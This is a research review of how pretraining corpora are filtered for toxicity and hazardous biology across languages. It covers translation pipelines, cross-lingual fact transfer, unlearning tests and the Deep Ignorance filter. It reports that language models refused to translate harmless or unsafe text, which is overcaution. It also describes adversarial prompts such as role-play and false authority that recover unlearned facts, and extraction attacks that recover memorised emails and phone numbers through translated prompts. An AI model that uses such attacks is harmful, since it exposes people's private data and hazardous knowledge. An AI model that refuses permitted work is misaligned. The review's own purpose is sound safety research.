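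That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o, but the labeled examples were at least Portuguese web pages, the same kind of text the classifier scores. The team published a toxicity score with each of the corpus's 116 million documents, so developers can choose their own threshold. The experiments with content scores covered educational and scientific text, so they don't show how filtering by toxicity would affect a model.

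Almeida and colleagues also tested FineWeb-Edu's English classifier, which rates educational value rather than toxicity, on Portuguese documents. It had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on Portuguese labels. A filter can therefore lose much of its accuracy in another language, even a European one with the same alphabet.

*From Data to Device* uses a simpler method for its German-first model. It takes pages that a language identifier labels as German, with no minimum confidence score, and removes any page where more than 0.5% of the words appear in the German and English versions of the list used for C4. A 1,000-word page with five listed words therefore stays, but a 100-word page with one is removed. This keeps long medical and legal pages that C4's rule would have deleted, but it can also let through a short burst of abuse in a long page. German also writes compounds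 as single words, so a filter that matches whole words would miss a listed insult inside a compound.

### Scanning errors and deliberate disguise

None of these projects describes testing its filter on deliberately disguised text. Celadon comes closest, because its training passages contain scanning errors, which also replace letters and break up words. But scanners damage harmless words as often as harmful ones, while people disguising text alter the words a filter would look for. Celadon could cope with scanning errors by relying on the undamaged words in a passage, but that would help less with a short insult whose only offensive word is altered.

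Disguise should work especially well against the perplexity method of Jansen and colleagues. Their filter keeps pages with high perplexity, and a spelling absent from the training pages raises perplexity because it is hard to predict. A filter trained on Wikipedia would be more likely to remove the same page, since it treats unpredictable text as poor quality. These predictions follow from how the two methods work and would need testing on real pages.

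The tokenizer in the German pipeline first converts variant forms of letters to standard ones and strips accents. *From Data to Device* describes this step for the tokenizer but not for the word-list filter. If the filter runs on the original text, it could miss a slur spelled with accented letters, which would still reach the model in its plain spelling. Running the same conversion before the filter would prevent this with little extra work.

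## Using an English filter on other languages: translation and shared representations

Developers who have no labelled toxic text in a language can still use an English filter. They can translate each page into English and score the translation. Alternatively, they can train a classifier on the vectors that a multilingual model computes. These vectors tend to be similar for texts that mean the same thing in different languages, so the classifier can score languages that had no labelled examples in its training data.

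### Translating before classifying

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), compared 27 pipelines in 17 languages. Each pipeline was a toxicity classifier, either alone or preceded by a translator. The five translators were NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and four large language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model that the team fine-tuned on translation examples. Eight of the nine classifiers were freely downloadable BERT-type transformers. The ninth was Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to answer "toxic" or "not toxic".

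The test texts came from ten datasets and were mainly posts and comments with human labels. The table gives the best AUC (in per cent) for each kind of pipeline. "Other data" means a classifier that read the original language but was trained on a different kind of text, which is usually the only option for a developer without labels. "Matching data" means one trained on text from the same source as the test.

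| | Original, other data | Original, matching data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 75 | 94 | 96 |
| Ukrainian | 64 | – | 85 |
| German | 67 | 81 | 82 |
| Portuguese | 69 | – | 79 |
| Italian | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Thai | 57 | – | 67 |
| French | 79 | 88 | 88 |
| Russian | 81 | 97 | 90 |
| Spanish | 88 | 92 | 91 |
| Arabic | 92 | – | 89 |
| Amharic | – | 88 | 99 |
| Telugu | 43 | – | 49 |
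| Kannada | 42 | – | 45 |
| Malayalam | 38 | – | 45 |
| Tamil | 42 | – | 44 |
| Hindi | 46 | – | 44 |
| Hebrew | 44 | – | 44 |

The study's main result is that translation beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. Four of those wins mean little because both methods scored below 50% in Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Tamil, ranking toxic comments below harmless ones more often than not. Both also scored below 50% in Hindi and Hebrew. Five of these six languages come from a single dataset, so someone may have read its labels the wrong way round, but that is only a guess. In the other ten languages, translation won in all but Arabic, by 3 points in Spanish and by 21 in Turkish and Ukrainian.

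The comparison is also somewhat biased toward translation. Bell and colleagues chose the best pipeline for each language by its score on the test texts, and they had up to 20 combinations of translator and English classifier to choose from, but only a few classifiers that could read the original. When they used the same multilingual classifier on both the translated and the original texts, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

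Translation did better than classifiers trained on matching data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). It scored 7 points lower in Russian, so labelled Russian comments would still be worth collecting.

The team then used one fixed classifier for each method to see what affected the gain from translation. The gain was larger for languages with more documents in FineWeb2 and for those whose translations scored higher on an automatic measure. Both factors affected the gain more with NLLB than with the large language models. If this holds, translation helps least in the languages with the fewest alternatives. But the evidence is shaky, because apart from Amharic, the languages with the fewest documents are the six with scores below 50%. Amharic has only 280,355 documents in FineWeb2, compared with 428 million for German, yet it has the highest score in the table.

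The LLM judge did slightly better on translations than on originals. It did better with translation in six of the seven lower-resource languages (presumably Amharic and the six doubtful languages), and an ordinary classifier reading the translation did better still, again in six of seven. But the judge was a small model by current standards, and Mendu and colleagues found that recall varied enormously between models given the same prompt, so a stronger judge might well reverse the result.

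### What translation does to harmful wording

Translation can make a text look less harmful than it is. Bell and colleagues point out that slurs and taboo expressions often lack a direct equivalent in another language. A translator may therefore replace a slur with the neutral name of the group. A code word is likely to be translated literally, which removes the only clue a well-informed reader of the original would have had.

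Translation can also make harmful text easier to detect. A translator that understands slang, or recognises a word despite its altered spelling, may write the plain English insult, which an English filter is good at catching. The WMT study did not test this separately, so it remains an inference from how translation works.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation systems can introduce toxic content or obscure it. According to the survey, these problems are likely to be worst with dialects, text that mixes languages, and languages with complex word forms. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for preserving harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with people checking the results. The researchers note that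 translation may still lose toxicity that is implicit or depends on context.

The WMT scores combine all these effects, so they show only that translation helped overall for most languages with usable scores. Detection of coded abuse could still have worsened if detection of open abuse improved by more.

### Translators that refuse

To build FanarGuard, a guardrail model for Arabic and English, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) translated hundreds of thousands of English examples, many of them harmful, into Arabic. *FanarGuard* explains that they used Google Translate because safety training often leads large language models to refuse to translate unsafe content.

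Three annotators rated over 200 of the translated prompts and answers, with an average score of 4.49 out of 5. One annotator gave one pair the lowest possible score because the translator had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". An error like that could move a page from one category of harm to another, or out of the filter's scope.

Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused to translate far more often in Thai than in any other language. Training it further on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. In a sample checked by hand, the retrained model translated every text that an automatic detector had marked as refused, though the detector had marked some of them wrongly. In Arabic, only 40% of the marked texts were real refusals. The retrained model also gave better toxicity scores in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more resources.

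When a model refuses to translate a page, the classifier receives a polite English refusal instead of the page's text. It would score the refusal as harmless and the pipeline would keep the page, so the filter could miss the worst pages. A careful developer would detect refusals and send those pages to a second check rather than delete them automatically, since models also refuse harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations in a standard test and PaLM-2 for 0.12%, though both models are now old. One sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, got through in Polish but triggered a content filter in Czech.

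### What it would cost to translate a web corpus

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million pages of the FineWeb2 corpus into English with Qwen3-32B, which took about 750 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Penedo and colleagues put the whole corpus at 5 billion documents, a thousand times as many, so translating all of it would take about 750,000 hours. That is about 23 times what Sabolčec and Messmer's team used to train all the language models in its experiments, and it would cost $1.5 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

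A second estimate comes from a project that translated in the other direction. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated 155 million English pages into 36 languages. Their 9-billion-parameter translator, Tower+, wrote about 1,000 tokens per second on each A100, an older chip. If FineWeb2's pages have the same average length as theirs, about 645 tokens, the calculation is:

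5 billion pages × 645 tokens ÷ 1,000 tokens per second ≈ 900,000 A100 hours

The real figure could be several times higher. At the speeds Idahl and colleagues quote, the 2.2 trillion tokens they released from Tower+ models should have taken about 820,000 hours, but the project used 3.1 million.

Small dedicated translation models need less compute. For each language, Idahl and colleagues split the 155 million pages into 100 jobs, each of which took 23 to 30 hours on two AMD chips. At that rate, FineWeb2 would need roughly 150,000 to 190,000 chip-hours. But these models translate one sentence at a time, so they can't use the previous sentence to interpret an insinuation. One of them also scored clearly below Tower+ in a small human evaluation of fluency.

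Hugging Face has already translated much of FineWeb2 into English. It used Gemma 3 27B to translate up to 50 billion tokens per language from more than 500 languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). A developer could run an English toxicity filter on these translations and remove the originals of any that it flags. However, the translation pipeline classified toxic or spam-like text at an early stage, so some of the pages that the filter should find may be missing from the translations.

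All these figures are for a corpus already filtered for language, quality and duplicates. Translating the raw crawl would take much longer, so translation belongs near the end of a pipeline.

### Training on shared representations

Sabolčec and colleagues needed only a thousandth of FineWeb2 because they used the translations to train a new classifier, which then reads the other languages directly. They started from two English quality classifiers: FineWeb-Edu's, and one from DCLM, an English corpus project, that looks for text resembling instructions and explanations. The English classifier scored each translation, and a small neural network learned to predict that score from a vector of the original page. In simplified form, training makes this error as small as possible, on average, over all pages *x*:

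error(*x*) = | *g*(*e*(*x*)) − *s*(*T*(*x*)) |

*T*(*x*) is the English translation, *s* is the English classifier's score, *e*(*x*) is a multilingual model's vector for the original text *x*, and *g* is the small network. Once *g* is trained, the pipeline no longer needs the translator or the English classifier. Unlike the Apertus toxicity filter, this method needs no labelled examples in the other languages.

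The team trained the adapted classifiers on about 5 million pages in 100 languages plus 1 million in English, then tested them by training language models on the top-scoring 10% of pages in each language. One-billion-parameter models averaged 41.4% on general tests when their pages were selected with the FineWeb-Edu version, compared with 38.5% for models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb2 without a quality classifier. Using a classifier trained on good text in each language gave 41.2%. The adapted classifiers also matched that classifier in tests with 8-billion-parameter models, but the differences were small because those models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens.

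The classifiers also worked on languages outside their training data. They scored encyclopedia-style articles higher than ordinary web pages even in Basque, which the team had left out of training and which is unrelated to any other known language. Scores for languages left out of training were lower overall. In languages beyond the largest 100, the scores tended to agree with those of three large-model judges, with one exception each for two of the judges.

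Similarly, *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes a multilingual model that produces such vectors, reports that a topic classifier trained only on French sentences kept over 99% of its accuracy, on average, across the other languages tested. *MuTox* (2024) used an earlier version of these vectors to detect toxicity, training a very small classifier on English and Spanish and running it on other languages.

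### Why harm is harder to transfer than quality

Sabolčec and colleagues mention toxicity only as a direction for future research, and their result may not carry over to it. Educational quality shows in a page's subject, structure and tone, which mostly survive a mediocre translation, but whether a page is hateful can depend on one word and on who uses it about whom. A vector representing the general meaning of a page may be almost the same whether the writer calls a group by its usual name or by a local slur.

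Translation errors also get into the labels. If the translator softens a slur only sometimes, the small network may still learn that the original word is a sign of harmful text, because it sees the word with high scores often enough. If the translator softens it every time, the network learns that the slur is harmless.

Quality and toxicity filters are also affected differently by scoring errors. A quality filter that keeps the top 10% of pages in each language only has to rank them roughly correctly, so the lower scores for unfamiliar languages don't matter. A toxicity filter with one threshold for all languages would miss more toxic pages in those languages. Removing a fixed share of pages from each language, as Apertus does, avoids this problem but creates others.

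FanarGuard's tests give some direct evidence on harm. Fatehkia and colleagues ran several guardrails on five public English safety benchmarks and their Arabic translations. The table shows average F1 scores.

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MD-Judge (7 billion) | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FanarGuard (2 billion) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

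MD-Judge's score fell by about two thirds when the same content was in another language, while Llama Guard 3's fell only a little. Fatehkia and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3's result to the multilingual ability of the Llama 3 models it is built on. FanarGuard did best of the four in Arabic after training on translated examples, which takes less work than translating everything a filter will read. But the Arabic benchmarks were also translations, so the scores don't show how well any of these models would handle abuse originally written in Arabic.

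Fatehkia and colleagues collected 1,448 questions and answers on matters sensitive in Arab societies, such as religion and family, to test judgements that depend on local norms. An answer that calls frog meat safe to eat, for example, would pass a general safety check but conflict with dietary rules in many of these societies. Three bilingual annotators rated how well each answer fitted local norms, and their agreement with one another was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. General-purpose model judges reached only 0.38 agreement with the annotators, while the best version of FanarGuard, trained on examples about these norms, reached 0.54. Filtering hateful text also requires knowledge of what people in a particular place find insulting, although breaking a social norm is not the same as abuse.

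## Facts learned in one language and recovered in another

A pipeline with a good English filter and weak filters for other languages keeps harmful pages in those languages. Experiments with invented facts and personal data suggest that models can use what they learned in one language when answering in another, so a harmful page missed in German could also affect an answer in English. How often this happens is much less certain, because none of these experiments filtered a pretraining corpus in one language and then tested the model in another.

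### How a fact crosses languages

A language model processes text in layers, each computing new vectors from the previous layer's. Vectors in the first layers closely reflect the words of the input, and the last layers prepare the next word in the right language. In the middle layers, a question and its translation often produce similar vectors, so a model that learned the answer to a question in German can also give it when asked in English.

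The model also has to express the answer in the language of the question, which is harder. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured the two steps separately. They fine-tuned copies of three multilingual models on facts mostly about invented people, using a single language for each copy, and tested the copies in up to 174 combinations of language and script. The table shows how much training raised the probability (from 0 to 1, averaged per token) that a model gave to the correct answer.

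| | Tiny Aya | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the training language | +0.85 | +0.84 | +0.76 |
| Question in another language, answer in the training language | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Question and answer in another language | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

More than half of the gain remained when only the question changed language, but little remained when the answer had to change too. These averages include many languages that the models barely know, and English did better. When only the question changed language, English was the best alternative for all three models, with gains of 0.64 to 0.66. When the answer was also in English, the gain was 0.25 for Qwen3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. If a filter missed a German page, an English-speaking user could therefore recover a fact from it more easily by accepting the answer in German and translating it.

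These gains probably overstate how much knowledge transferred between languages. Skow and colleagues compared each fine-tuned copy with the original model, but fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the answers, which would make correct answers more probable even if the model had learned no facts.

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on facts about 200 invented people in four languages, then asked about some of those people in four other languages. Google's Gemma3-12B answered 77% to 80% of these questions correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered 24% to 43%. Both models answered almost perfectly in the languages they were trained on. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the facts came from fixed lists of attributes such as hobbies and nationalities.

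In both studies, models learned the facts through fine-tuning on a small set of examples that contained little else, so the results don't show what a model would learn from a page in a pretraining corpus.

### Personal data recovered through translated prompts

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) examines personal data that models memorised from the web during pretraining. The team took English passages from the Common Crawl part of the Pile that led up to 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, and used Gemma 3 27B to translate the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They then gave seven models the 200 tokens before each item, in each language, and counted a recovery only if the model wrote the item exactly.

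The table shows the number recovered from the English passages, then from the French ones. The percentage is the French count divided by the English count.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles | 548 → 492 (90%) | 591 → 479 (81%) | 1,020 → 426 (42%) |
| Email addresses | 329 → 195 (59%) | 328 → 210 (64%) | 726 → 121 (17%) |
| Phone numbers | 388 → 111 (29%) | 285 → 54 (19%) | 495 → 18 (4%) |

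Italian and Spanish gave similar results. German was lower for handles and much lower for phone numbers.

The models had probably not seen the translated passages before. A web search for 600 of them found no exact copy, and the closest match was 47% similar. A French page could still give the same email address in a different context.

Nazare and colleagues attribute the higher percentages for Llama and Qwen to multilingual training, since GPT-J trained mainly on English. Model size can't explain the difference, because GPT-J is about as big as the larger Qwen model. But the models also differ in age and training data, and only GPT-J and the smaller, related GPT-Neo models are known to have trained on these passages. Training the same model several times with different shares of non-English text would provide a controlled test.

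Guessing may also explain part of the gap. Handles and email addresses often resemble their owner's name, so a model that finds the name in the passage could sometimes work out the rest without having memorised it. Such guesses would hold up better in translation than exact memories. In French, the three models recovered similar numbers of handles, and GPT-J's percentage is low mostly because it recovered so many more in English. Phone numbers are better evidence because they are far harder to guess. Llama and Qwen recovered three to six times as many phone numbers as GPT-J from the French passages, despite recovering fewer from the English ones.

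Losing the original wording reduced recovery more than changing the language did. When the team rephrased the English passages without translating them, the models recovered only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as from the originals. They recovered about a tenth as many from passages rephrased in another language. Someone who has a faithful translation of the text before a phone number already has most of the page, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would reveal in response to ordinary questions.

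Recall of well-known content may depend less on exact wording. Nazare and colleagues cite an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, who machine-translated book passages into languages in which the books had never appeared. GPT-4o still named the title and author 69% of the time. However, the web contains many discussions of famous books and probably only a few copies of most email addresses.

The team also looked for the shared representations themselves, using cosine similarity:

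similarity(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (|*x*| |*y*|)

Here *x* and *y* are the model's vectors at the last token of two versions of a passage, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. For passages about Twitter handles in Qwen2.5 7B, the average similarity to the English original was 0.67 for French, Italian and Spanish translations, 0.49 for English paraphrases, and 0.38 for paraphrases in other languages. Similarity was generally highest in the middle layers.

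This fits the idea of shared representations, but similarity did not predict recovery across models. Llama 3.2 3B had a similarity of only 0.38 for translated handle passages, yet it recovered a larger share of handles than either Qwen model. Nazare and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To show that the similar vectors cause recovery, they would have to alter the vectors and see whether recovery stops.

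### Forgetting in one language

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Researchers have tested whether a fact unlearned in one language can still be recovered in others, which resembles filtering training data in only one language. The comparison is indirect because a filter keeps the page out of the training data, whereas unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the fact and may only train it not to answer. A fact that remains in another language may therefore have survived because the removal was shallow, not because the fact transferred between languages.

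In one test, Skow and colleagues taught nine models the same facts in six languages. They then trained copies of the models to forget those facts, using examples in one, three or all six languages.

| Languages used for forgetting | Answers that gave the full fact | Gibberish answers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Making the models forget the facts in English alone left more than half of the answers intact. But the models had learned each fact directly in five other languages, so this doesn't show that facts spread from English. The closest parallel is a filter that removes the English copy of a harmful document but leaves copies in five other languages.

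Unlearning in all six languages produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. Filtering in more languages shouldn't have the same effect. Unlearning pushes a trained model away from certain answers, which can damage its writing, while the main drawback of filtering is that it deletes useful text.

The same study also tested models that had learned the facts in only one language, which is more relevant to transfer. All three unlearning methods it tried removed at least 97% of the added knowledge in the training language. The RMU method reached 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages, while GradDiff did so in 71%. Since the result depends so much on the method, it can't be a simple measure of how closely languages are connected inside the model.

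Training a model to forget a fact in one script can leave the fact largely intact in another. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget a fact using romanised Hindi questions, which are written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The pattern held across two model families and two unlearning methods. A filter that missed romanised Hindi would create a different problem, because the model would learn from the text in that form.

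### Translated questions and adversarial prompts

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found very little leakage through other languages. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on English facts about invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove 40 facts about two of them. When they translated the 40 questions about these facts into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. Adversarial prompts in English, such as role-play and false claims of authority, succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

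Gupta and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as equivalent, because the two tests used different prompts and different measures of leakage. For the adversarial prompts, a second model rewrote failed attempts and tried again, and a third model scored how much of the answer had leaked, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. A hand check of ten answers found that this rule had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one correct answer.

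For the translated questions, the team used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They counted scores above 0.3 as leaks but had not checked this threshold against human judgement. If the reference answers were in English, a correct answer in Hindi would score close to zero. This would fit the leak rates, which were 10% for German, 5% for Spanish and zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues describe a related problem with ROUGE-L. After unlearning, one of their models answered an English question with "lobos", Spanish for "wolves", which is correct but doesn't match the reference.

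Even the plainest English prompts, which asked the question directly and requested a full factual answer, succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. So adversarial prompting can't account for most of the gap, which must come from the change of language, the repeated attempts, the different measures, or some combination of these. To separate these causes, the team could translate the adversarial prompts into the other languages and use the same judge for all the answers. It would also help to know how often the model answered the translated questions correctly before unlearning.

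### Which facts persist elsewhere

An average score for each language can hide a fact that has disappeared in one language but remains in another. In Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, the Knowledge Persistence Score counts such cases. For two languages *a* and *b*, the calculation is:

persistence(*a*, *b*) = facts the model fails to give in *a* but gives in *b* / facts it fails to give in *a*

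The final score for *a* is the average over the other languages compared, and lower is better. The team taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then made it forget some of those people in the same eight languages. They kept Afrikaans and Spanish out of both steps. The table gives the scores for one unlearning method, NPO, by the share of people the model had to forget.

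| | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing in English, present in Afrikaans or Spanish | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Missing in English, present in another trained language | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Missing in Bengali, present in Afrikaans or Spanish | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Missing in Bengali, present in another trained language | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

If the model failed to give a fact in English, it usually failed in the other languages too. Failure in Bengali was a much weaker sign that the fact was gone, presumably because the model is worse at Bengali and fails more often for other reasons. An auditor who tests in a language the model handles badly may therefore wrongly conclude that a fact is gone.

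The scores are small but above zero for all eight languages. The 1% test covered only two people and 38 facts, so its figures are rough. The team also left people's names untranslated, so each name was the same string in every language. On real web pages, a Bengali or Russian writer would often spell a name in another script, and less knowledge might carry over between languages.

### Toxic output in 17 languages

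Everything so far concerns facts, but toxic text may also teach a model a tone or a prejudice, which could cross languages differently. The large multilingual test of toxic output is *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly the first halves of real web documents. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, generating ten continuations per prompt and scoring them with Perspective. Those models are from an earlier generation, but the more recent HAVOC test covers only English.

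The multilingual models generally produced more toxic continuations in languages with less available text. GPT-3.5's average toxicity score (out of 1) was 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. For Aya-101, an open multilingual model, the averages were 0.179 and 0.212. These differences are modest, and Perspective, which scored the continuations, may give equally toxic text higher scores in some languages than in others.

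Many of the prompts came from mC4, a multilingual corpus whose developers removed pages with the same word list as C4. In nine languages, including Czech, French and Arabic, Jain and colleagues found that less than 0.01% of the sampled mC4 pages were toxic. Yet the multilingual models wrote highly toxic continuations in Czech. If they had trained on Czech text this clean, their toxicity would have had to come from other languages or from the prompts. But the models' training data varied, and the team had translated an average of nearly a third of the prompts in these nine languages because it found so few toxic originals. The Czech result therefore only hints that models can carry toxicity from one language into another.

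### Filtering one language only

An English-only filter is not a reliable way to keep harmful knowledge out of English answers. Models can learn a fact in one language and use it in another, and this effect appears to be larger in models that handle several languages well. But the strongest evidence from pretraining is for transfer from English to other languages, while the concern with an English-only filter is transfer into English. Skow and colleagues tested this direction, but only with facts that models learned in fine-tuning.

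A developer who can't filter every language has to choose which ones to filter first. Skow and colleagues faced a similar choice in unlearning. When most of the languages had little text available, unlearning in the worst sets of three languages left about twice as much knowledge in the remaining languages as unlearning in the best sets. It is unclear whether the choice would matter as much for a filter. The amount of harmful text in each language, which unlearning tests don't consider, could easily matter more.

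A direct test would pretrain four models from scratch on the same English and German text, adding a set of invented facts in different ways. One model would get the facts in neither language, one in English only, one in German only, and one in both. The German-only model represents an English filter that works perfectly alongside a German filter that misses everything. The researchers would ask all four models about the facts in English and calculate:

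transfer = (*G* − *N*) / (*E* − *N*)

Here *G*, *E* and *N* are the shares of English questions answered correctly by the German-only, English-only and neither-language models. A result of 0 means that the missed German pages made no difference to English answers, and 1 means that they helped as much as English pages did. Subtracting *N* removes the effect of lucky guesses and of anything the models could work out from the rest of the corpus. The fine-tuning studies could not fully remove these effects.

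The facts should be harmless, such as the steps of a made-up industrial process, and worded in varied ways so that the test measures knowledge rather than recall of one passage. The number of copies should range from one to several hundred. The researchers would need to repeat the test with a language that has little text and one that uses a different script. They should also ask each question plainly and with adversarial prompts, and accept correct answers in any language.

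The team could use the same models to test whether the effects of toxic text carry over between languages. They could invent an ethnic group, describe it neutrally in German and English, and add insulting pages about it only in German. If the model trained on those pages then wrote more insulting English continuations about the group than the model that had seen no insults, it would have carried the prejudice from German into English.

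## Removing hazardous biology from training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Technical writing about dangerous pathogens has a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used that vocabulary to filter a large English corpus, then trained language models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions. The models trained on filtered text knew much less of the targeted information, and adversarial prompts recovered little of it. However, these models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. The filter's first stage also probably misses documents that don't use its listed English terms.

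The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases open models. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of such a model can't monitor its prompts or recall the copies, so a model that never learned hazardous information is safer than one that was only trained to withhold it.

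### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The team tested models with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public benchmark called Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, rather than asking for dangerous instructions. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Specialists wrote them to cover background knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The questions test facts, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could help someone make a weapon.

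The benchmark comes with 24,453 papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, a database of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues used the first collection as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep. Here, "hazard-related" means text like that in the first collection.

### A blocklist, then a classifier

To build the blocklist, the team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from the hazard-related papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazard-related papers. According to the main text, the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but the appendix puts the number at 15,231, the part of the collection set aside for training. The final list has 6,178 terms, some of them ordinary biology terms such as "bioinformatics"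 and "inactivated vaccine".

A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go into the training data with no further check, as 91.58% of the main corpus did. Documents with two or more go on to the second stage.

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a transformer that the team trained to recognise hazard-related text. It can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The pipeline splits longer documents into pieces and removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold, so a long harmless introduction can't dilute a dangerous passage.

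Nearly all the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in lectures, news articles and exam questions. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers in those forms, and had a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages. In total, the classifier trained on 198,184 documents.

O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes a document even if the classifier gives it only about a 1% chance of being hazard-related. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would have removed just 0.94% of the main corpus.

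Deep Ignorance compares two main versions of the filter. The models trained first on the main corpus and then on a smaller set of higher-quality text. The two versions differ only in how they treat this second set.

| | Main corpus | Late-stage text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Blocklist only, 8.42% removed | Blocklist only, 9.36% removed |
| Weak filter | Blocklist only, 8.42% removed | Blocklist and classifier, 4.96% removed |

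The blocklist alone removes any document containing two listed terms. In the late stage of training, the team replaced the documents removed by the weak filter with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. The team also trained a model with both filtering stages applied to all the training data.

Filtering took little computation. Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed for training, and the weak filter added 0.61%. Generating the classifier's training examples with Llama took about half of the 0.83%. Running the classifier took only about 0.25%, because the blocklist left less than a tenth of the documents for it to check.

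### What the filter's recall figure leaves out

The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% on test documents based on the benchmark's papers. When the team added web pages labelled by Llama, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%. They report these figures only for the blocklist, not for the classifier.

The second recall figure doesn't show how well the blocklist works on web pages, because Llama had labelled only pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist was therefore certain to catch every hazard-related web page in the test. Adding these 1,027 guaranteed catches to the first test's 9,782 hazard-related documents is enough to raise recall from 98.02% to 98.21%.

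The test on papers has a similar limitation. About three quarters of its hazard-related documents were rewritten versions, but the instructions for turning papers into articles and lectures required the model to keep all technical terms. These versions would still contain most of the listed terms, so the test doesn't show how well the list catches the same knowledge when it is written in plainer words.

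The web labels are more useful for estimating precision. Llama classed only about 11% of the flagged web pages as hazard-related, even though it had instructions to choose that label in borderline cases. The blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents from the main corpus, and if the labelled pages were representative, roughly 30 million of them were not hazard-related. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software code.

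By the same figures, about 3.9 million of the flagged documents would be hazard-related. If those were 98% of all such documents in the corpus, the blocklist missed roughly 80,000 others. The real number could be much higher, because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on ordinary web pages. They considered it too difficult to label enough of the corpus, and judged the filter mainly by how the resulting models performed.

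### Training the models

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web corpus DCLM, and the last 50 billion were a mixture of more DCLM pages, academic papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of questions and instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to replace what the filter removed. The models had the same design and settings and differed only in their data, so the experiment is the kind of controlled comparison that Mendu and colleagues left for future work on toxic text.

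The models were small by current standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, and included more science than usual in the late stage of training to help it reach that score. The unfiltered model had to have some hazardous knowledge for the team to test whether filtering prevented a model from learning it.

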